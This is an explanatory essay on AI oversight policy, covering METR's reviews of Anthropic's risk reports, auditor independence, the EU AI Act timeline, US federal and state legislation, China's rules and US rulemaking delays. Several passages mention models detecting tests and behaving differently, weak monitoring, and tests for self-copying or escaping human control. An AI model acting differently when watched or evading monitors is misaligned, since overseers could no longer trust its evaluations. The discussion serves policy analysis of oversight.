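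Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to make its models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, since an argument based mainly on limited capabilities weakens with each more capable model.

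The reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled reader with only the public version would probably have judged the monitoring too favorably, because expertise doesn't make up for missing information.

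The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's document. Anthropic also had the right to remove passages or veto publication. It did neither, and METR says the minor changes it made after Anthropic's comments did not affect any conclusion. But if Anthropic had vetoed publication, readers might never have learned that the review existed.

Testing the models directly would still leave some doubt, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. This makes a good result weaker evidence of safety.

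METR had much more access for two assessments that it published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI R&D. METR had been more critical of the February edition in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low.

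METR's greater access did not extend to everyone else. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe the important ones in general terms. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers, a reasonable concern that a regulator might share. But the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to weigh it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on questions where another expert might disagree.

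Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, sees this as a problem for the whole field and argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, scientists who earn nothing from faster AI development could join the debate about standards, and everyone could see which investigators were competent. She points to METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which explained its methods in an appendix but left out the prompts and code.

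Governments can also receive secrets in confidence. Drug makers give the Food and Drug Administration manufacturing details that they would not show a competitor. An AI agency with similar powers could examine what Anthropic redacted without helping its rivals. The public would then have to trust the agency instead of METR, and CAISSI has weakened the case for doing so by no longer publishing.

### Private auditors under public oversight

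Ball would rather give most of the checking to private organizations. He compares AI companies' safety disclosures to the accounts of a listed company such as Walmart. If the law made Walmart publish its income but didn't require an audit, investors couldn't tell whether the figure was true. In practice, private firms audit the accounts, a private nonprofit writes the accounting standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees the system. The private bodies that Ball wants for AI would also work under federal oversight. Insurers could require these bodies' checks even without a new law.

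His main argument for private bodies is that they could avoid the government's difficulties with hiring, buying technology and running things efficiently. They could pay market salaries and use AI for much of the work. (Ball discloses that he advises or is affiliated with several organizations in this field and holds a small stake in an AI insurance startup.)

Cotra's objection concerns the weakest part of the comparison with accounting. Financial auditors compare a company's figures with detailed standards that the profession has refined over decades. In her view, AI companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove cleanly, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She therefore thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence first. Auditors can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised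 or whether its filters were switched on, and the failure with the contractors' chats suggests that such checks are worth having. But auditors can't yet determine whether the tests would reveal a dangerous model, because that is still an open scientific question.

This gap makes box-ticking likely, as Ball himself warns. If auditors have a list of procedures to check but no agreed measure of risk, a company can pass just by completing the list.

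The more familiar danger is capture, in which the checker comes to serve the company it checks. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, and collapsed the next year after its accounts turned out to be badly misleading. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and by creating a board to inspect auditors.

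Better evidence comes from India, where the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in an experiment published in 2013. Industrial plants in the state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The researchers made these changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Smoke is also much easier to measure than the risk of losing control of an AI system. Still, the experiment suggests that auditors' honesty depends heavily on who chooses and pays them.

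AI evaluators don't yet work under anything like those conditions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". It also said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. Amodei had earlier compared such embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges rejects the comparison. He argues that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants, while a bank can't withdraw its supervisor's authority. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR might have to recuse itself under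 the independence rules that apply to accountants.

METR has published serious criticism of Anthropic more than once, which counts against the idea that it simply tells the company what it wants to hear. Its reviews are weaker evidence on the question of authority, because an honest evaluator may still lose its access after an unwelcome finding, and will know this while it writes. A law could fix that by guaranteeing access and having someone other than the company select the evaluator. The social ties would be harder to fix by law, because few people understand frontier models well and many of them know one another. That shortage also makes it hard for the government to hire experts.

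Cost to new entrants seems the most manageable of Ball's objections. Based on an AI model's analysis of official filings, he estimates that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average, but the burden is heavier for small firms. If a thorough safety audit cost $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay 0.05% of its revenue, and a startup with $50 million would pay 10%. Legislators could exempt small companies or subsidize their audits. A subsidy is probably safer, because a small company might build a very capable model before it had much revenue.

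Even with private auditors, the government would need experts of its own. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal, employs hundreds of people. Many are experienced accountants, because recognizing a poor audit requires that expertise. An agency that oversaw AI auditors would need fewer specialists than one that did all the testing itself, but it would compete with the auditors and the AI companies for the same small group of people, and would probably offer the lowest pay.

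## Passing a law

### The life of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the proposal's central duties will first apply in December 2027. For EU laws of this type, the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, each adopt a position on the Commission's draft. Negotiators then work out a common text that both must approve.

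The draft of the EU's AI Act sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set detailed duties for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. A model that can screen applicants, write poems and explain chemistry doesn't fit this scheme, because it has no single intended use. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The Council adopted its position six days later and left most of the detail on general-purpose AI to a later Commission act. Parliament was still working on its version and added duties for the makers of such models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had lobbied against binding rules. The compromise of December 2023 put light duties on most general-purpose models and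 heavier ones on the most powerful.

The law firm CMS (2026) and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) give the dates from August 2024 on.

| Date | Step | Main reasons for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | |
| December 2022 | Council adopts its position | Governments disagreed about the definition of AI and about police uses |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | Committees disputed who would lead, members filed over 3,000 amendments, and ChatGPT raised new questions |
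| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text | Disputes over general-purpose models and police facial recognition |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | Legal checks, translation into 24 languages, final votes |
| February 2025 | Bans apply | Planned six-month transition |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | Planned 12-month transition |
| July 2026 | Digital Omnibus amends the Act | Late standards, and pressure to reduce the burden on companies |
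| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | The Omnibus moved the date from August 2026 |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | The Omnibus moved the date from August 2027 |

For stand-alone high-risk systems, the whole process will have taken almost 80 months. Parliament and the Council needed 26 months to adopt their positions, six to agree on a text and eight to finish the formalities. The Act then gave companies 24 months to prepare, and the Omnibus added another 16. About half of the total time therefore falls after the Act entered into force.

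The postponement happened partly because technical standards were late. The Act sets requirements for companies, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves the method of meeting them largely to European standards. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, before the Act's text was final, and wanted them by April 2025. The standards committees, which work by consensus and rely heavily on volunteers from companies, missed that deadline. The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. They were due by February 2026, but Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes them as still in draft when the Omnibus appeared in July.

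In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause in applying the EU's AI Act. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed a delay.

Under that proposal, the duties would start some months after the Commission confirmed that the necessary standards and guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. The final law dropped the link to the standards and made those deadlines the start dates, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* calls a fixed timeline. This lets companies plan around known dates, but the duties will not start earlier even if the standards are finished well before then.

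The slow start had one benefit. If Parliament had finished when the Council did, the Act would have contained very little about the models that now worry regulators most. The 16-month postponement is harder to defend this way, though it may do less damage than the pace of AI suggests. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, time horizons double more than four times in 16 months, but a hiring program can treat applicants unfairly whatever its time horizon. The duties on general-purpose models, where capability matters more, kept their original date.

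### Congress

By about February 2026, 145 AI bills had been introduced in the Congress that began in January 2025 and one had passed, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. In mid-June, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected bills, still listed only that one as enacted. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven more got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

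Congress enacts only about 1 or 2% of the bills its members introduce on any subject, so one law from 145 AI bills is not far below the usual rate, which would produce about two. Such counts also tend to miss AI provisions inside larger bills, such as the annual defense act. The law that passed, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, is stronger evidence of the difficulty of regulating AI, because it imposes no safety duties on the companies that build frontier models. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a report.

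The TAKE IT DOWN Act also moved quickly. Its sponsors introduced it in January 2025, the Senate passed it unanimously in February, and the House followed by 409 votes to 2, according to TCAI's *AI Legislative Update* (2025). President Trump signed it on May 19. (An earlier version had passed the Senate in 2024 and then run out of time in the House.)

Broader bills met resistance from the people who decide what gets a vote. In September 2026, after AI companies had issued dire warnings about their own models, Trump called the issue a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that neither party had agreed on a plan. Senate Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were preparing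 a bill but hadn't released it, and Thune wasn't sure it would gain any support. The FRONTIER Act, the broadest bill already introduced, had sponsors from both parties, but some Democrats and AI safety advocates disliked it because it would also override state laws.

### The states act first

California's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, about six months after its introduction. It would have made the largest developers test for catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He argued that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public false confidence, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked experts for advice, and they reported in June 2025.

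Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure, exactly one year after the veto. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. California took about 20 months to get from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53, half as long as the EU needed, but SB 53 is far narrower than the AI Act.

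Colorado, like the EU, passed a broad law on high-risk uses of AI and then retreated before the main duties applied. Its 2024 law would have made companies guard against discrimination when AI helped to decide who got a job, a home or medical care. In 2025 legislators failed to agree on amendments and postponed the main duties to mid-2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a case study in how hard broad frameworks are to put into practice. In May 2026, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based mainly on notices to consumers.

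Most state AI laws are much narrower. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 159 enacted in 2025 and 109 in the first half of 2026, on subjects such as companion chatbots and insurers' use of AI. Only Illinois seemed likely to join California and New York in 2026 with a full frontier law. Its legislature had passed a bill that added yearly outside audits.

### The fight over state laws

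A valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, which lawyers call preemption. AI companies want a single national rule because they sell the same model in every state. Opponents answer that Congress has written hardly any national rules, so blocking state laws now would leave very little regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

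The Trump administration then tried to achieve some of this without Congress. In an executive order of December 2025, it told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law could already override laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that neither the president nor the commission has this power. Colorado rewrote its law before a court ruled on challenges by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Legislators had been trying to narrow the law since 2025, so the challenges were probably not the only reason.

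It isn't clear how much federal pressure has held the states back. Brennen found that the number of states that had enacted AI laws by July 1 fell from 39 in 2025 to 29 in 2026, but the number of laws fell only from 121 to 109. If the threat over broadband money had worked, the states with the most to lose should have held back most, but he couldn't yet see that pattern.

By late November 2026, no federal statute had settled whether federal law overrides state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on AI development for three years. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, the subjects frontier laws cover. But its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed, like the federal minimum wage. Someone would then have to decide whether a state law that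 requires more reports but fewer audits is "more protective".

All unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could lead to a federal standard but won't end the differences between states. Trump can veto any such bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

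### China's four-month rule

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on generative AI on April 11, 2023. It took public comments for a month and issued the final version with six other agencies in July. The rules took effect on August 15, about four months after the draft. In those four months, the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act and began negotiating with the Council.

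Agencies issued the Chinese rules under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy, without going through the legislature. The regulator could also build on earlier rules, which had created a register of algorithms and security assessments for online services, and on rules for synthetic images and audio that had taken effect that January. A fair Western comparison would be an agency using its existing powers. China's attempt at a general AI statute has also moved slowly. The government planned to send a draft to the legislature in 2023, but by 2025 the legislature's annual plan no longer listed one.

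This speed had drawbacks. The rules require services to uphold "core socialist values", a phrase vague enough to give officials wide discretion, and no company can ask a court to strike the rules down. Critics could comment, but no elected opposition could force a vote on their objections.

The regulator listened to some complaints, probably including the industry's. The April draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate and retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. The final version requires effective measures to improve the data and drops the three-month deadline. It also exempts systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, which would leave out most internal deployment.

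The 2023 rules were unusually fast even for China. The rules on recommendation algorithms took about six months from draft to entry into force, and those on synthetic media took nearly a year. The rules on labeling AI-generated content also took almost a year, from September 2024 to September 2025, and those on facial recognition took about 22 months.

Democracies can also pass laws quickly. In March 2021, a month before it proposed the AI Act, the Commission proposed a certificate that would let people prove their COVID-19 vaccination or test status when traveling. Parliament and the Council passed that law by the same basic procedure, and it applied from July 1, three and a half months after the proposal. The AI Act took 40 months. The certificate law was much shorter, and governments badly wanted to save the summer tourist season, but the difference still suggests that governments are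 not slow by nature.

### Slow procedure and deliberate delay

Some delay comes from the procedure itself. A bill has to wait for its committee, for time on the floor, for a second chamber and, in the EU, for translators. Other delay is deliberate. A company may lobby for more time, a party may want to deny its opponents a success, or a leader may fear that a rule would help a foreign rival. Legislators also sincerely disagree about what the law should say, which took up much of the AI Act's 40 months. Faster procedures would reduce the first kind of delay but would do little when the speaker of a chamber doesn't want a vote.

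People who want delay can blame the calendar, so a shortage of time is easy to confuse with a choice to wait. In September 2026, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he didn't see AI legislation getting a vote, citing the tight schedule and other priorities. The House was about to leave Washington until early November. A group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. A leader who wanted such a bill could have found more time for it, so the shortage of time in the House was at least partly a choice.

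Comparing bills under the same procedure helps separate the causes. The Omnibus needed approval from the same bodies as the AI Act and took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that it arrived "at the very last minute", nine days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. The approaching deadline gave everyone a reason to finish. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a similar case in Congress. Both comparisons are limited because easy bills pass quickly under any procedure. A proper study would match bills by length, number of affected companies and public support, and check whether those that threatened a powerful industry still took longer.

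Records of who asked for what can also help, but they need careful reading. Stanford HAI found that industry's share of witnesses at congressional AI hearings rose from 13% in 2017–18 to 37% in the current Congress, while academia's fell from 26% to 15%. This could mean that companies have gained influence, or only that they now build most of the models and know most about them. Private demands and drafts would be more informative. In the EU case, late standards and corporate lobbying both made a postponement more likely, so the outcome alone can't show which mattered more, but minutes or emails from the negotiations over the fixed dates might.

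The new Congress will be a better test of how much the leaders mattered, because it will have different leaders but the same committees, two chambers and 60-vote hurdle for most Senate bills. If a bill like the FRONTIER Act gets a floor vote within a few months, the old leaders were probably a large part of the obstacle. If it stalls again, procedure or disagreement about its content becomes a more likely explanation. A floor vote is a better measure than a law here, because Trump could veto the bill.

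China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, so merely having rules can't decide the race between China and the United States. To support his argument about losing to China, Johnson would need evidence that a particular American rule would slow American companies more than China's rules slow Chinese ones. His argument is stronger against the moratorium he was attacking than against a requirement to publish a safety framework.

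### Ways to save time

Legislatures know that they are slow, and they have three common ways to avoid returning to the same subject every year.

Legislatures can delegate the details and later updates to an agency. This can be fast, as it was with China's generative AI rules, but it can also just move the delay from the legislature to the agency. Congress told the US Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for appliances such as refrigerators and air conditioners by fixed dates. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office reported that the department had missed all 34 deadlines that had come due, some by as much as 15 years. It cited an estimate that delays for just four types of product would cost consumers at least $28 billion in lost energy savings.

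A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It can make a law passed quickly easier to accept, because opponents know that it will end. The EU's COVID certificate, for example, was due to expire after a year. Parliament and the Council extended it once, and it lapsed in June 2023 when countries no longer needed it.

A sunset clause can also end a law that people still want. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. It expired at the end of September 2025, while Congress was fighting over the federal budget, and a spending bill temporarily revived it six weeks later. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have extended it through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The draft's three-year limit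 on preemption would also work as a sunset clause, and whichever side liked the result less could wait for the preemption to expire.

A review date is milder, since the law stays in force while officials reconsider it. In 1998 Congress made it illegal to break the digital locks on copyrighted works, and told the Librarian of Congress to decide every three years which uses to exempt. The first review, in 2000, allowed two narrow exemptions. Later reviews added many more, including some for security researchers and people repairing cars or phones, without Congress having to pass a new law each time. But a review can lead to an unpopular decision. In 2012 the Librarian declined to renew the exemption that let people unlock newly bought phones to use them with another carrier. Congress restored it by statute in 2014.

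## Writing a rule that survives in court

When Congress leaves the details of a law to an agency, the agency usually has to write them through notice-and-comment rulemaking. It publishes a draft rule, takes public comments, answers them and issues a binding rule. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 set out this procedure in a few short paragraphs, but later Congresses, presidents and judges added most of the work it now involves. Companies harmed by a rule can sue, so officials prepare for a lawsuit from the start.

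### The steps and what they protect

An agency first needs legal authority, because it can regulate only what a statute allows. This requirement keeps the choice of whom to regulate with elected legislators. Establishing that authority takes little time if Congress has just passed a law on the subject. If the agency has to rely on a law older than the technology, its lawyers may spend months on a legal theory that a court later rejects.

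The agency then gathers evidence and analyzes what the rule would do. A 1993 executive order requires it to weigh costs against benefits if the rule is "economically significant", meaning it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. Other laws require it to study the burden on small businesses and get White House approval before collecting information from companies. This work protects people from expensive rules that achieve little. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), officials said the paperwork and small-business requirements took the most effort. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had spent more than $13 million on expert panels, meetings and analysis for one group of seven drinking-water rules.

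Next, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) generally has up to 90 days to review the draft. It reviews the rule again before the agency issues the final version. These reviews give the president, who answers to voters, some control over unelected officials, and they let other agencies object to conflicts with their own rules. GAO followed 12 rules through this process and found that 10 changed, 4 of them in the text of the rule. One change let makers of dietary supplements discard reserve samples after two years instead of three.

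The public can then comment on the draft, often for 30 to 60 days. Comments can reveal mistakes and better alternatives, and they give the people affected a say. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), however, organizations that comment regularly and can afford technical submissions dominate the process. For a rule on frontier AI, these organizations would probably include the few companies that hold the information the agency lacks. The comment period is short, but it adds to the work beforehand. Courts strike down final rules that readers could not have foreseen from the draft, so the agency has to nearly finish the rule before publishing the draft.

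Answering the comments takes longer than collecting them. The agency must respond to every significant objection and explain its choices, because a court can set aside a rule it finds "arbitrary" or "capricious". *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that agencies often cite comments they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Officials may do this to build a record they can defend in court.

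The duty to give reasons also protects existing rules. In 1981 the Reagan administration canceled a rule that required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court overturned the cancellation two years later, partly because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. An agency therefore has to go through much the same procedure to repeal a rule as to adopt one.

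A major rule generally takes effect at least 60 days after an agency issues it. Congress can use this time to cancel the rule by a simple majority in each chamber, if the president signs the resolution. In 2001 it canceled a rule on repetitive-strain injuries that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had worked on for about ten years. Once a rule is canceled, the agency may not issue a substantially similar one unless Congress passes a new law. This gives legislators a check on the powers they have delegated, but it can waste years of work.

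Finally come the lawsuits. Johnson (2008), in *Ossification's Demise*, found that companies and other opponents challenged 75% of the economically significant rules that the EPA issued from 2001 to 2005. Judges sometimes suspend a rule while they hear the case, and if they send it back, the agency may have to repeat some of the steps. (Agencies can skip the comment stage if they have good cause, such as an emergency.)

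### How long a rule takes

GAO measured how long four agencies took to write 16 rules issued between 2006 and 2008. The average was just over four years from the start of work to the final rule, and the times ranged from about one year to nearly 14. The average was just over a year for four rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission, just over three years for four from the Department of Transportation, five and a half years at the EPA, and seven years at the Food and Drug Administration.

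Sixteen rules are too few to represent the whole government, and the agencies could only estimate when work on each began. But for most of the rules, at least half the time had passed before the public saw a draft. A company or legislator who counts only from the draft's publication will therefore miss much of the delay.

Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) covers far more rules. The organization, which campaigns for stronger regulation, analyzed two decades of federal records and found that economically significant rules took 2.4 years on average. The average was 3.4 years for rules finished in 2015 and 3.8 for those finished in the first half of 2016. At OSHA the average was 12.5 years. Its rule on silica dust took more than 19 years, and the agency estimated that it would save over 500 lives a year. If so, finishing it five years sooner would eventually have saved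 about 2,500 more people.

Agencies issue more rules near the end of a presidency. The average may have risen in 2015 and 2016 partly because they were finishing old projects, which would raise it even if nobody was working more slowly. The averages also leave out rules that agencies gave up on. Public Citizen found that rules with an extra early round of public comment took 4.4 years, about twice as long as those without it, but agencies probably add that round when they expect a rule to be difficult.

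A more recent average would be hard to compare with these. The *Regulatory Reform Report*, a White House list of what agencies completed in fiscal 2025, counts 646 actions that removed or loosened requirements and only 5 significant ones that regulated. The 646 include ending the requirement that airline passengers take off their shoes and removing sampling rules for pumped bacon. Only 218 of them changed the Code of Federal Regulations. The time an agency takes to delete an obsolete rule is a poor guide to how long it would need to write a new one for AI.

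### Has procedure made rulemaking too slow?

Many legal scholars believe that added procedure and court review have made US rulemaking slow and rare. The law professor Thomas McGarity popularized this thesis, known as ossification, in 1992. If it is right, a government that wants to keep up with a fast-moving technology should start by removing procedure, perhaps including some court review.

In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee tested the thesis on 2,718 rules from the Department of the Interior, which regulates matters from mining to endangered species. They chose the department because its main agencies existed before ossification supposedly began. They matched proposals to final rules and compared 1950–1975 with 1976–1990, when ossification should have set in. If the thesis were correct, the department should have issued fewer rules in the later period, taken longer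 over each, abandoned more proposals and relied more on informal policies.

Only the prediction about speed came true. The department issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period. It completed nearly 88% of its proposals, compared with nearly 89% before, and showed no general shift to informal policies. But it finished only about 65% of the later rules within a year of proposing them, compared with about 90% of the earlier ones, and took about two years to finish 90% of the later rules.

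Yackee and Yackee did not consider this a serious delay, and they found that the extra time may have had some benefit. The average National Park Service proposal grew from 1,161 words to 3,206. In 1959 the service said only that it had considered all relevant matters, but in 1986 it answered comments on a rule about protest signs near the White House with nearly 6,000 words. People could now see why the agency had rejected their arguments, although longer documents aren't always better reasoned.

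Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the study had measured the wrong rules. Most rules are uncontroversial, and he agrees that agencies can issue those quickly. He thinks the problem lies in the roughly 100 economically significant rules a year, whose high stakes give opponents reason to fight. A large sample of minor rules would hide the problem.

Pierce also objected to measuring the time from the proposal. A study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution had found an average of four years of work before the proposal and one and a half after it. Pierce applied that ratio to the Interior rules and concluded that many of them probably took six to eight years in total. That goes too far, since there is no reason to expect the same ratio for a rule on a fishing season. But he is right that counting from the proposal leaves out the period in which officials try to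 make a draft safe from lawsuits.

It is less clear that the courts cause most of this early delay, as Pierce believes. A draft may also wait because a minister-level official has other priorities, and the agencies in GAO's study kept almost no records of staff time that could separate these causes. When courts do reject a rule, the damage is often repairable. Yackee and Yackee cite a study of 61 cases in which the federal appeals court in Washington sent rules back between 1985 and 1995. In only five did the agency fail to recover at least part of what it had wanted. (That doesn't count the rules that agencies never attempted because they expected to lose.)

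The evidence from the EPA is mixed. Johnson found that the agency generally finished its rules of 2001–2005 within one and a half to two years, and that the ones with the heaviest procedural requirements did not take much longer. But he warned that the agency might look fast because it was avoiding the most contentious rules. His figure is much lower than GAO's five and a half years for the EPA, probably in part because GAO counted the early work.

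Pierce's reading seems more accurate for technology rules that powerful companies oppose. The federal government first proposed to require airbags or similar protection in 1969 but did not adopt a lasting requirement until 1984. By 1983 it had published about 60 notices on the subject. Procedure was only part of the problem, because administrations also reversed one another and Congress intervened, but each reversal meant going through the rulemaking process again.

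A new technology alone doesn't make rulemaking slow. The Federal Aviation Administration issued one of the 16 rules in GAO's study, on private spaceflight with passengers, two years after Congress authorized it in December 2004. The industry was tiny, and the rule relied heavily on telling passengers about the risks. A rule that makes AI developers report test results might go about as smoothly. One that stops them from using a profitable model would probably go more like the airbag rule. Each comparison rests on a single case, though, and Pierce admits that nobody had yet timed a large sample of high-stakes rules from start to finish.

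### Old statutes and new technologies

Since 2022 the Supreme Court has made it riskier for an agency to apply an old statute to a new technology. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which dates from 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have chosen another. The Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright*, a case about whether herring fishers had to pay for government-required monitors on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still find the agency's view persuasive, and they must respect a choice that Congress clearly left to the agency.

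Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine and rejected the EPA's claim that a provision of the Clean Air Act let it shift electricity generation away from coal.

The new approach has changed how internet access is regulated. In 1996 Congress distinguished "telecommunications services", which the Federal Communications Commission can regulate much like telephone companies, from more lightly regulated "information services", but didn't clearly say which category home broadband belonged to. Over the next three decades the commission changed its answer several times, and under *Chevron* the courts upheld both answers. In January 2025 a federal appeals court applied *Loper Bright*, decided that broadband was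 an information service, and struck down the commission's latest rule against blocking or slowing websites.

That decision helps companies, which no longer have to expect a different reading under each president. But the commission cannot regulate broadband as a telecommunications service unless Congress changes the law or a higher court disagrees. An AI agency with only old statutes would face a similar problem. As AI changes the economy, the need to regulate it grows, but opponents can also more easily argue that regulating it is a major question, which may weaken the agency's case for acting under an old law.

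Congress can reduce this risk by explicitly authorizing an agency to regulate AI and to fill in specified details of the law. Courts would then have less to interpret, although they would still check the agency's reasons. This is one of the best arguments for a new AI statute, even a short one.

Under another 2024 decision, *Corner Post*, the usual six-year deadline for challenging a rule starts when the rule first harms the company suing, not when the agency issues it. A startup founded in 2035 could therefore challenge an AI rule issued in 2027. In an industry with many new companies, a rule may never be entirely safe from a lawsuit.

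### The reporting rule for AI developers

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful AI models report on their work. By one account mentioned earlier, the rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs the executive order |
| January 26, 2024 | Commerce sends a mandatory survey to known developers |
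| September 11, 2024 | Commerce publishes the proposed rule |
| October 11, 2024 | Comment period ends |
| January 20, 2025 | President Trump revokes the order |

The draft rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), the government's daily journal, would have required companies to report every quarter on their training plans for the next six months, how they protected their models from theft, and what their safety tests had found. Those tests included checks on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy itself. The Commerce Department would have kept the information confidential.

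Congress had not passed a law on AI safety, so the department relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information to check whether American industry can supply the military. The act suited some questions, such as how many companies were building advanced models, but applying it to safety tests took a longer argument. In the Federal Register, the department explained that the armed forces might put these models into aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software, where an unreliable model could kill people. Critics thought a defense-supply law was the wrong basis for general AI oversight. *Loper Bright* came out two and a half months before the proposal, so a judge would not have had to defer to the department's reading of the act. But a reporting duty for a few companies would have been harder to attack as a major question than a licensing system.

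No court ruled on the proposal. The department had not issued a final rule when the order was revoked, 101 days after comments closed. In early 2026, FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*, an independent record of the rule's published documents, still listed only the proposal.

The procedure was not especially slow. The Defense Production Act exempts its rules from most of the Administrative Procedure Act and normally requires only 30 days for comments. The department still needed more than ten months to publish a draft. An election ended the effort less than 15 months after it began, when it was an ordinary rule at an early stage by the standards of GAO's study.

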